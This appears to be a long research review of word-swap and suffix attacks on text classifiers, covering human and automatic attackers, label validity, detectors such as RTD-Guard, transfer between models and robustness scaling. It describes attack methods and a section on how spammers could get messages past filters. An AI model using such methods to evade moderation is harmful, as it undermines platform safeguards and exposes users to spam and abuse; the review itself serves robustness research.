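(The two studies' sentence limits aren't on the same scale. Hauser and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does, while Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to score similarity. A score of 0.90 from the first isn't necessarily laxer than 0.98 from the second.)

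### What strict limits throw away

A filter can also be too strict. Morris and colleagues set minimum scores at which the average judge agreed that the meaning was the same. Hauser and colleagues object that this discards every good swap that scores lower, and the workers in their own study accepted some swaps that scored well below 0.90.

In one example from Morris and colleagues, the attack seems to succeed while preserving meaning. A reviewer warns people off a religious film but adds that "this could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT's prediction switched from negative with 99.1% confidence to positive with 86.6%. The two words aren't quite synonyms, but the praise is about as faint as before, and most readers would probably still label the review negative. TFAdjusted found no acceptable edit for this sentence, so BERT is counted as robust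 on it.

The kind of swap that a limit of 0.90 allows is also a problem. Given what Chiang and Lee found about word similarity, the limit probably favours edits like "film" to "films" and rules out many ordinary synonyms.

TFAdjusted seems to have tested few replacements per sentence. It made 27 queries per MR sentence on average. If it used about one query per word to rank the 20 or so words, as TextFooler does, it had around seven left for trying replacements. BERT withstood most of those, which is good evidence that it is robust to very close substitutes but much weaker evidence about the many other ways a person could reword the sentence.

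Some bad edits also pass the limits, since an average rating of 4 can include examples that score 3. Judges often disagreed, and at the chosen setting the most popular of the five answers got an average of only 5.6 votes out of ten. The 5% to 14% that remains on the review datasets is therefore uncertain, and it is probably too low because the choice of edits was narrow.

### People as attackers

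People can judge meaning while they edit, so they might find good adversarial examples that automatic filters miss. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw the model's new answer and confidence, and the interface highlighted the words that most affected the answer.

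The workers first practised on easier tasks. When they could write any review they liked, they fooled the model 80% of the time. When they had to edit an existing review but could change its meaning, they fooled it 86% of the time. In the main task they also had to preserve the meaning and the grammar, and their success rate on 170 reviews fell to 48.8%. Researchers with experience in language processing had a lower success rate than the workers.

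A separate group of crowdworkers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews and of versions of the same reviews produced by four automatic attacks. One of these attacks, SememePSO, replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning. The query counts are averages for successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Texts with added grammatical errors | Queries |
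|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

The workers were surprisingly bad at preserving the sentiment, even though they were told to. Perhaps watching the model's confidence fall encouraged them to gradually weaken the reviewer's opinion. Their successful edits weren't significantly more or less natural than those of any automatic attack.

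Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews for which an attacker fooled the model and kept the sentiment. For people it is about 28%, twice the 13.9% that TFAdjusted achieved on IMDB, though against a different model. For TextFooler it is about 92%, which is probably somewhat too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral. Even so, most of the large gap between TextFooler's 92% and TFAdjusted's 13.9% must come from the difference between keeping a review's sentiment and keeping its meaning.

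In one of their examples, a reviewer wonders how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" they have ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which on its own turns an insult into praise. Raters who saw the whole edited review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative, but RoBERTa classified it as positive. A strict similarity filter would rightly reject the swap because it changes the meaning of the phrase, but RoBERTa's answer is still wrong because the review as a whole remains negative.

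People needed only 10.9 queries on average, which Mozes and colleagues present as their main advantage. That count leaves out the queries needed for the highlighting, which requires the model to score the review again with each word masked. This would add a couple of hundred queries for a typical IMDB review. People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes to complete the main task of four reviews each.

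A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined how the workers chose their words, using only the examples that kept their sentiment. Automatic attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In TextFooler's swaps, the original word was typically about 12 times as common in the training data as its replacement, whereas in people's swaps it was less than twice as common. People also chose sentiment words more often than most of the attacks did, both as words to replace and as replacements. They showed almost no tendency to start with the words the interface marked as most important, so they may not have relied much on the highlighting, although edits to those words succeeded more often.

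The follow-up also suggests how a strict word limit would affect human edits. People's swaps had an average word similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.43 for TextFooler's. These scores can't be compared directly with the limit of 0.90, because they come from a different set of word vectors from the one TextFooler uses (otherwise its average couldn't be below its own minimum of 0.5). But if people's swaps were only slightly closer than TextFooler's, a limit that rejects nearly all of TextFooler's swaps would probably reject most human swaps too. All of these human edits came from reviews that kept their original sentiment.

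### Newer attacks, and who checked the labels

Word-swapping attacks have improved since 2021, and some researchers now have people relabel the altered texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe an attack that uses only the model's label, not its confidence. It starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then searches for versions with fewer and milder changes. It fooled BERT on 94% of the MR sentences, using up to 100 queries each and changing 12% of the words, and on 89% of the IMDB reviews, using up to 700 queries each and changing 4% of the words.

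Ten volunteers then labelled 50 of the altered texts from each dataset. They gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR sentences. On those figures, about 80% of the attempts on IMDB and 66% of those on MR caused BERT to make a real error. Long reviews probably keep their original label more often because the unchanged sentences still make the reviewer's opinion clear.

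Guo and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to label altered texts from a run with fewer queries and to report whether it fully understood them. On AG News, it labelled 87.4% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 89.4% of the originals, although it reported fully understanding only 15.5% of the altered texts. A language model is an imperfect stand-in for a human reader, but these results fit the idea that a news story can be badly garbled and still be recognisable as sport or business.

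Language models can also rewrite the whole text, which removes most of the clumsiness but doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses one language model to explain why the target classifier chose its label, turn the explanation into instructions, rewrite the text accordingly and score the new version's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack accepts scores of at least 6 or 7, depending on the model, and the paper reports no systematic human check of the labels.

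That gap is serious because some of the published examples look faulty. In one, a tweet rates a woman out of ten and calls her by an insulting name. The generated instructions ask for a version without hateful or offensive language, and the rewritten tweet calls her "this person". A moderation model that accepts this version may well be right. In another, a false statement that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee becomes a statement that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and needs its own fact-check. The paper acknowledges that its rewritten hate speech often seemed less aggressive, so its success rates include an unknown number of cases where the classifier was right.

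Quick readers can also miss a change in meaning when the text is fluent. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) deals with language models that review scientific papers, not with classifiers, but its human judges scored meaning and naturalness separately. PAIR, an existing attack, got moderate scores for naturalness but failed to preserve the abstracts' meaning.

Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) found that more natural texts can be less likely to fool a classifier. They used a small language model to write new examples around the words that most influenced the classifier, and had three crowdworkers decide the correct label of each. On hate speech, judges found 73% of the texts from their best version natural, but only 21% fooled the classifier. For TextFooler, the figures were 53% and 69%. *NaturalAdversaries* tested new texts rather than edits, so it doesn't directly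 show how much fluency would reduce the success of an attacker who has a particular message to send.

More recently, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier designed to tell true stories from invented ones. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote personal accounts to try to change the classifier's answer. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. The classifier was a version of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, with 78% accuracy, and the study used only accounts that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

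| Direction | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented story passes as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True story passes as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

For the validity check, 349 other people read short summaries of the original stories and judged whether each version followed realistically from its summary. Llama's versions scored as well as the originals. The human versions scored lower, so Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated ones before calculating these results. The test is fairly loose, since a rewrite can omit or add a good deal and still fit a three-sentence summary.

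Unlike in sentiment analysis, rewording a story can't change its correct label, because whether the story is invented depends on what happened to the writer. But the classifier relies on traces of invention in the writer's own wording, and Llama may remove them when it replaces that wording with its own. People can barely detect lies from text, so human readers can't reliably give the right answer when the model fails. The result exposes a weakness in using such a classifier, but it isn't much like BERT misclassifying a film review that people still judge correctly.

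Paraphrasing alone produced some of the effect. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true, compared with 53.8% on Llama's first attempt with the adversarial instructions. Someone who has a language model tidy up an invented story could therefore get it past the classifier by accident.

### What an evader needs

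Someone trying to get past a filter needs the new text to do the same job as the old one, whether or not it means exactly the same thing. In *From Insight to Exploit*, for example, a spam message about an "important customer service announcement" becomes a polite note about changes to a monthly bill. The sentence similarity score is only 0.29, far below TextFooler's minimum of 0.88, but the new message still asks the reader to call the same number. It therefore fully serves the spammer's purpose, and a filter that passes it has made a mistake.

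The rewritten tweet's similarity score was high enough for the attack to accept it, but the edit turned an insult aimed at a woman into something fairly polite. If a filter makes people post that version instead, it has achieved much of what the platform wanted.

Awkward prose is a problem for evaders who need to persuade someone, as Dyrmishi and colleagues argue about phishing and fake news. It is less of a problem for those who only need readers to recognise an insult or see a link. Evaders can also read the candidate edits and discard the bad ones, which automatic attacks in experiments usually can't do.

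Even the low success rates that remain under strict limits may be enough for spammers. If a spammer has 20 very different messages and an attack has a 10% chance of working on each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The results for real messages on the same theme wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. The spammer also needs a way to test the messages. Guo and colleagues point out that sending a filter many similar texts costs money and makes the attacker easier to detect, so a platform can make evasion harder by limiting how often anyone can try.

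## Do the words that flip a prediction follow the training data's statistics?

Attacks keep the replacement words that lower the correct label's score the most, so those words are clues to what the model responds to. If the model learned shortcuts, the replacements should be words that occurred mostly with the wrong label in the training data, and they should fool other models trained on the same data. If the model handles unfamiliar words badly, the replacements should be rare in the training data but needn't occur more often with one label than another. If attacks exploit faults specific to one trained model, the replacements should follow no pattern in the data and should rarely fool another model.

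### Counting the swapped words

For four attacks, Hauser and colleagues counted how often each removed word and its replacement occurred in BERT's fine-tuning data. They then checked whether each word was relatively more frequent in the text's true class than in any other. The last two columns show the share of words for which it was. For words with no link to any class, that share would be about 25% on AG News, which has four classes, and 50% on Yelp, which has two.

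| Dataset and attack | Median count, original | Median count, replacement | True class, original | True class, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67.31% | 24.63% |
| AG News, PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60.04% | 16.06% |
| AG News, BERT-ATTACK | 585 | 344 | 65.92% | 22.91% |
| AG News, BAE | 617 | 4 | 52.66% | 9.31% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 72.79% | 44.60% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 74.56% | 33.76% |
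| Yelp, BERT-ATTACK | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75.27% | 35.55% |
| Yelp, BAE | 4,601 | 44 | 76.03% | 41.87% |

TextFooler's replacements are almost exactly at chance on AG News and only slightly below it on Yelp. So TextFooler seems mostly to remove evidence for the right label rather than add evidence for a wrong one. That can be enough to flip a prediction, as when "pleasing" replaced "delightful" in the toy classifier.

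PWWS fits the shortcut prediction better, because its replacements are well below chance on both datasets. The lean is most reliable for BERT-ATTACK on Yelp, because its replacements are common words. But the lean needn't come from a shortcut. Judges in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted only 7% of BERT-ATTACK's swaps, and an attack that turns praise into criticism will also replace words typical of positive reviews with words typical of negative ones.

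The percentages for rare words are noisy. If 60% of a word's uses in reviews generally are in positive ones, and the word occurs 19 times in the Yelp data, there is still a 19% chance that most of those 19 occurrences are in negative reviews. Words that never occur in the training data aren't most frequent in any class, and Hauser and colleagues don't say how they counted them. If they counted them as misses, rarity alone would pull the percentages below chance. This may explain BAE's 9.31% on AG News, where half of the replacements occurred four times or fewer.

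Hauser and colleagues suspect that attacks limited to similar words depend on words the model doesn't know. Part of the fall from 736 occurrences to 18 would happen with any synonym swap, because running text is mostly common words and lists of synonyms are mostly rare ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Less is More* that word-swapping attacks lower the frequency of a text's n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) in about 90% of cases. The same doubt applies to this finding, because changing a word in a sentence a person wrote will usually produce a less common phrase, whether or not it fools a classifier.

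Rarity isn't necessary for an attack either. The crowdworkers whom Mozes and colleagues recruited often made RoBERTa misclassify texts by using words nearly as common as the ones they replaced. And a word that occurs only 18 times in AG News may be common in BERT's pretraining data.

### Swaps chosen from counts alone

A more direct test is to choose the swaps from the training data's statistics, without consulting any model, and see whether they work. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, did this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association between a word and a label that Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI. For a text with the right label z and one possible wrong label z′, they ranked each swap of a word w for a synonym v by

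h = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(v, z)] + [PMI(v, z′) − PMI(w, z′)].

The left bracket is the evidence for the correct label that the swap removes, and the right bracket is the evidence for the wrong label that it adds. With more than two labels, the right bracket is summed over all the wrong ones. The researchers then applied the highest-ranked swaps to up to 30% of the words in each text. PWWS, the comparison method, queried the model 98 to 178 times per text.

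| Models attacked | AG News, counts only | AG News, PWWS | MR, counts only | MR, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 63 classifiers | 39.6% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.2% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

Against BERT, choosing swaps by training-data counts alone achieved nearly 60% of PWWS's success rate. This is probably the best evidence that prediction-flipping swaps follow the training data's statistics. A comparison with random synonyms at the same replacement rate would strengthen it, since replacing 30% of a sentence's words could hurt accuracy whichever synonyms were used.

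Some of the swaps seem to exploit chance patterns in the data. In the MR data, "toilet" occurs only in negative sentences and "bathroom" only in positive ones, so replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" is a good way to attack a negative review. Film reviewers' habits seem unlikely to explain this, but MR is a small dataset and each word probably occurs only a handful of times. Other swaps on the list reflect real differences in usage. "Mediocre" is harsher than "average", and critics do call good dramas "harrowing".

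*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) attributes adversarial examples in text to chance associations between neutral words and labels in the training data. If two labels are equally common and a neutral word occurs five times, the chance that all five occurrences have the same label is 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would seem to predict a label perfectly. An attacker with enough words to choose from will often find a synonym that happens to be associated with the wrong label.

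This account combines the predictions about shortcuts and rare words, because rare words are the ones most likely to have a strong accidental lean. Unlike the annotator bias that Gardner and colleagues modelled, an accidental lean in any particular word gradually disappears as the dataset grows. (A larger dataset also contains new rare words, so the problem wouldn't disappear altogether.)

Models do seem to use such words. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese question matching, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times in training and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. A tool that estimates each word's influence on a prediction ranked biased words among the top four about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, far more often than random words.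 A neutral word that occurs exactly three times would meet this definition of bias a quarter of the time if the labels were equally common, so many of the biased words probably met it by chance.

The effect on the models' predictions was less consistent. When a biased word had the most influence, models predicted its label about 6% or 7% more often on one test set. On another, the effect ranged from a 26% increase for one label to a slight decrease for the other.

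### Comparing two corpora

Accidental links and the habits of one group of writers should both disappear in a different dataset, while "terrible" should be a bad sign anywhere. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used this to separate genuine clues from spurious ones in three steps:

1. They used BERT's attention scores, which indicate how much each token contributes to the summary vector, to list the words that mattered most to its predictions.
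2. They computed the same scores on a second dataset, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews, and moved words up the list if they mattered much more in one dataset than in the other.
3. They replaced each remaining word with its synonyms and dropped it from the list if the model's accuracy barely changed. This was meant to remove words like "delicious", which are genuine clues but only for restaurants.

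Three crowdworkers then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment of sample sentences. These are the shares of the top 50 words that they judged to be shortcuts:

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The shortcuts included "sitcom" for films, "patio" and "burgers" for Yelp, and brands such as Pyrex for kitchen products. In one complaint about a container that let bread go mouldy, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

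Step 3 matters most here because it is a small adversarial attack. Keeping only the film-review words whose synonyms changed the model's answers raised the share of shortcuts from 4% to 32%. This supports the idea that synonym swaps tend to work on words the model shouldn't have relied on. But the crowdworkers judged about two thirds of the selected words to be genuine clues to sentiment. So unless the synonyms changed the meaning, the model was also sensitive to swaps of words it was right to use.

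### Spotting the replacements

If attacks depend on rare words, a detector that looks for rare words should catch them. FGWS, a detector from 2021, replaces the rare words in a text with their most common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then drops sharply. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared FGWS with their own detector, RTD-Guard, which doesn't use word frequency. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA, a language model pretrained to spot tokens that another model had replaced. It masks the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its answer changes by more than a set amount.

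The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 10% of ordinary texts by mistake. The classifier was BERT.

| Attack | FGWS, AG News | RTD-Guard, AG News | FGWS, Yelp | RTD-Guard, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| TFAdjusted | 64.1% | 100% | 79.7% | 100% |

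FGWS's results suggest that most successful attacks involve rare words. Zhu and colleagues say that FGWS weakens when an attack doesn't depend on rare words, but this doesn't explain its trouble with BAE, whose replacements on AG News were the rarest in Hauser and colleagues' counts. A more likely reason is that BAE's replacements often aren't synonyms of the original word, so swapping in a common synonym of the replacement doesn't restore the original meaning.

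RTD-Guard's success suggests that TextFooler does more than remove evidence. If it only removed evidence, masking a replacement shouldn't help, because the original word would still be missing. Yet in one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, BERT labelled an altered sports story as science and technology with 63% confidence before masking and as sports with 98% confidence afterwards. Deleting the suspicious tokens worked almost as well for detection as masking them. So at least some replacements push the model towards the wrong label, even though TextFooler's replacements don't lean towards that label on average in the training data.

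The words' effect on the prediction could come from associations that BERT formed in pretraining, or from the fragments into which it splits an unusual word. In one text, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and it is unclear how BERT represents the new phrase.

Many successful attacks are also easy to undo. Hauser and colleagues attacked a BERT model that they had already trained on texts with swapped words, then masked a random 5% of the tokens in each successful example. This restored the right answer for 63% of examples on AG News and 59% on Yelp. Some masks must have covered swapped words, but with so few masks per text, many of the examples must have been only just across the boundary between two labels.

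### Do the same examples fool other models?

Yuan and colleagues tested how well examples transfer among their 63 classifiers, which included LSTMs, convolutional networks and three members of the BERT family. They attacked each model and ran the successful examples through the others. These are the average shares of PWWS's examples on AG News that fooled a second model:

| Examples made against | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled BERT family |
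|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

More than half of the examples failed to fool even other models of the same type, so much of each attack's success depends on details of one model. But except in attacks on the BERT family, a third or more usually fooled a different type of model too, which is too many to explain by faults unique to one model. The biggest influence on transfer, ahead of architecture and size, was whether the two models take whole words, word fragments or single characters as input. We would expect this if models learn different shortcuts from the same data depending on their input units.

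Yuan and colleagues also used an ensemble of six models to compile a fixed list of word swaps. These swaps succeeded against BERT on 33.0% of the AG News texts without any queries, about the same rate as PWWS. Similar swaps caused all 63 models to misclassify one business story, changing "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web" and "executives" to "administrators".

An adversarial example can also transfer between models for reasons other than a shortcut. If a swap changes the correct label, every good classifier should change its answer, and the example will appear to transfer perfectly. People therefore need to check the labels before a transfer study can provide much evidence about shortcuts. Models trained on the same data also lack the same words, so they may fail on the same swaps.

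Kuleshov and colleagues attacked four kinds of model on Yelp, changing about 10% of the words. A direct attack lowered accuracy by 44 to 62 points, while examples made for another model lowered it by only 4 to 14. The 14-point drop occurred when a convolutional network was given examples made against naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each word by how often it occurs with each label in the training data. Examples made against an LSTM lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 9 points. An attack on naive Bayes is bound to exploit word counts, so its better transfer suggests that the neural networks had learned some of the same counts, although most of the accuracy lost in a direct attack had other causes.

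### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation is geometric and doesn't depend on particular words. A classifier represents a text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The share within 1% of the radius from the surface is 1 − 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 3% in three dimensions, 63% in 100 and more than 99.99% in 1,000. If the texts with one label filled a region of this kind, nearly all of them would be close to its edge, and a small change could move them across it.

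Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, examined this idea with LSTMs whose word vectors had between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. They admit that the geometry alone doesn't establish a cause. A text can be near the edge of a cloud of texts without being near the boundary between two labels, and an attacker who has to use real words can move a text only in some directions.

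Their results don't support the simplest version of the explanation, that more dimensions make a model easier to fool. On IMDB, a TextFooler-style attack reduced accuracy to 26% with 100 dimensions and 28% with 1,100. On a dataset of tweets, the larger models had higher accuracy under attack, at 65.4% against 56.4% for the smaller ones.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues stress a different result, that attacks work well only on a model with the same number of dimensions. On IMDB, the accuracy of models attacked directly fell to between 22% and 33%, while the same examples left models of other sizes at 68% to 86%. They contrast this with images, where attacks transfer more easily between models with different numbers of dimensions. But the experiment lacks a crucial control, a second model with the same number of dimensions and a different random start. Examples made for 950 dimensions transferred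 about as badly to 1,000 as to 100, which suggests that the attacks failed because they were used on a different model, whatever its size.

### Features or bugs?

Image researchers have had a similar dispute. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, that is, if E[y · f(x)] is positive for images x with labels y of +1 or −1. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy that correlation with small changes to the image.

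Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and altered each one imperceptibly until a model assigned it to a different class. They then labelled it as that class, so a person might see a picture of a dog mislabelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new model was right 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, all the photographs in a class received the same wrong label, so a model relying on what people can see would learn a consistently wrong rule. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. This also explains transfer, since models trained on similar data will tend to find the same patterns.

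Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common these are. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starts and checked how much an altered image changed their predictions. If the predictions barely changed, the attack had exploited a "bug" specific to the original model.

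By this measure, 64% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were close to pure bugs when each pixel value could change by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The share fell to 15% at a limit of 5 and to almost zero at 8. When Crawford and colleagues designed examples not to transfer, a new model trained on them learned almost nothing useful, with 11.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs. After a random crop, rotation or change of colour, 86% of those examples went back to their original label, compared with about 5% of ordinary attacks. The text examples that random masking undid behave more like the bugs, though masking a word is a much cruder change than shifting a picture.

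No one seems to have published the relabelling experiment for text. The examples it needs have existed since 2021, when Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on whole training sets and collected 103,026 successful examples from AG News and 179,335 from Yelp. They kept the correct labels because they wanted to make BERT more robust. Someone could instead give each text the label that BERT wrongly chose, train a new model on those texts alone and test it on ordinary news stories or reviews.

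The result would be harder to interpret than it is for images. A swap that turns praise into criticism makes the new label partly correct, so people would have to check the altered texts. News topics would be a better choice than reviews, since bad synonyms rarely change a story's topic. The attack would also have to use fairly common words. A faint pattern of pixels can be present in every photograph, but a word that occurs 18 times in 120,000 stories will be missing from nearly every test story, so a model could learn its associations perfectly without scoring any better.

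Crawford and colleagues' test would be easier to adapt. It would require several copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same texts from different random starts, and valid adversarial examples made against one copy. Training more copies on a separate half of the data would then help distinguish accidental links like "bathroom", which should mostly disappear in that half, from writing habits found throughout the dataset.

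## Brittleness in larger models, prompted models and synthetic tasks

Researchers can also test the artefact explanation without fine-tuning a model on a human-labelled dataset. They can ask a language model such as GPT-4o whether a film review is positive without showing it any labelled reviews, which is called zero-shot classification. A model not fine-tuned on IMDB can't have learned IMDB's artefacts by fine-tuning. Researchers can also train a model on texts and labels that a program generates by a fixed rule, so there are no annotators whose habits the model could learn. If attacks still succeed in either case, dataset artefacts can't be the whole explanation.

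The test is imperfect. Language models learn from web text, which may include the dataset and, even if it doesn't, contains many of the same associations between words and opinions. Models can also pick up accidental patterns from the few labelled examples that people often put in the prompt. In synthetic tasks, the rule that generates the texts can create patterns of its own.

The opposite result, in which a prompted model resists edits that fooled BERT, would also be hard to interpret. The model might resist them because it was not fine-tuned, or because it is better at processing language in general. Llama 3 70B, for example, has more than 600 times as many parameters as the smaller BERT and was trained on far more text.

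### Matching passwords and comparing words

The best evidence from rule-generated tasks comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a label, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several newer Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest models.

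| Task | Question | Pythia, smallest | Pythia, largest | Qwen2.5, smallest | Qwen2.5, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | Is this review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot replies is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
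| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | not run | not run |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | not run | not run |

A program generated the last two tasks. In WordLength, ties count as a win for the first word. Both prompts include an instruction to ignore anything after the second word or password. The attacks only add text there, so they can't change the correct answer, which few experiments in this field can guarantee. For the other four tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of altered texts by hand.

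They used three attacks, all of which append nonsense:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and tries again with new ones until the model fails or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens, but uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for them, then keeps the best one in each round. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* groups it with HotFlip.
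- BEAST builds up 25 tokens one at a time, choosing from tokens that a small language model suggests and keeping the seven best partial endings at each step.

In one PasswordMatch example, GCG attacked a text containing the passwords "spinodal" and "distraught" by adding a string that begins "answers doing critics&". Howe and colleagues set the number of GCG rounds separately for each task so that the success rate would not stay near 0% or 100%. They used ten rounds for PasswordMatch and two for WordLength. On WordLength, the larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones.

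Annotators' habits cannot explain these failures, but WordLength's rule does make the length of one word a clue to the answer. Suppose both words have 3 to 12 letters, with every length equally likely. A model that looked only at the first word and answered "first" whenever that word had at least seven letters would be right 75% of the time. A small model might rely on this clue, much as NLI models rely on the hypothesis. PasswordMatch is a cleaner test. Unless the program draws matching and mismatched passwords from different lists, neither password alone is a clue to the answer, so a model with 99.5% accuracy must be comparing the two.

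A better argument for blaming the data is that nothing follows the second password in the unaltered examples. The instruction to ignore later text is the same in every example and never makes a difference, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to follow it. On this account, the fault is still in the training data, but removing artefacts wouldn't fix it, because the problem is a lack of examples where the instruction matters rather than a misleading link between a feature and a label.

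The results also concern appended gibberish. They show that brittleness can arise without annotators, but they don't show that the models would fail when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

### How much does size help?

Larger Pythia models were often harder to fool. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and had no clear benefit on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia, and Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large pretraining dataset is part of the reason.

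The Helpful results provide little evidence about brittleness, because the models could barely do the task. An accuracy of 60.9% with two possible answers is what a model would get if it could solve about 22% of the examples and chose at random on the rest. Nearly two thirds of its correct answers would then be correct by chance. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish these from answers to examples the model could solve.

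Spending more on the attack had a much more regular effect than increasing the size of the model. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log κ + b.

The quantity ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so the odds grow in proportion to κᵃ. If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds. A success rate of 1% becomes about 2%, 50% becomes 67%, and 90% becomes 95%. The slope a was usually, but not always, smaller for larger models, so extra computation helped the attacker less. Because the success rate depends on the attack budget, a model that looks robust at ten rounds may not be at a hundred.

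### Training against the suffixes

Howe and colleagues then trained the models on attacked texts. In each round they attacked 200 more training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They made the attack stronger as training went on.

Five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. The quick improvement fits the idea that the original training data lacked texts with odd endings, since the models learned to handle such endings once they had seen some.

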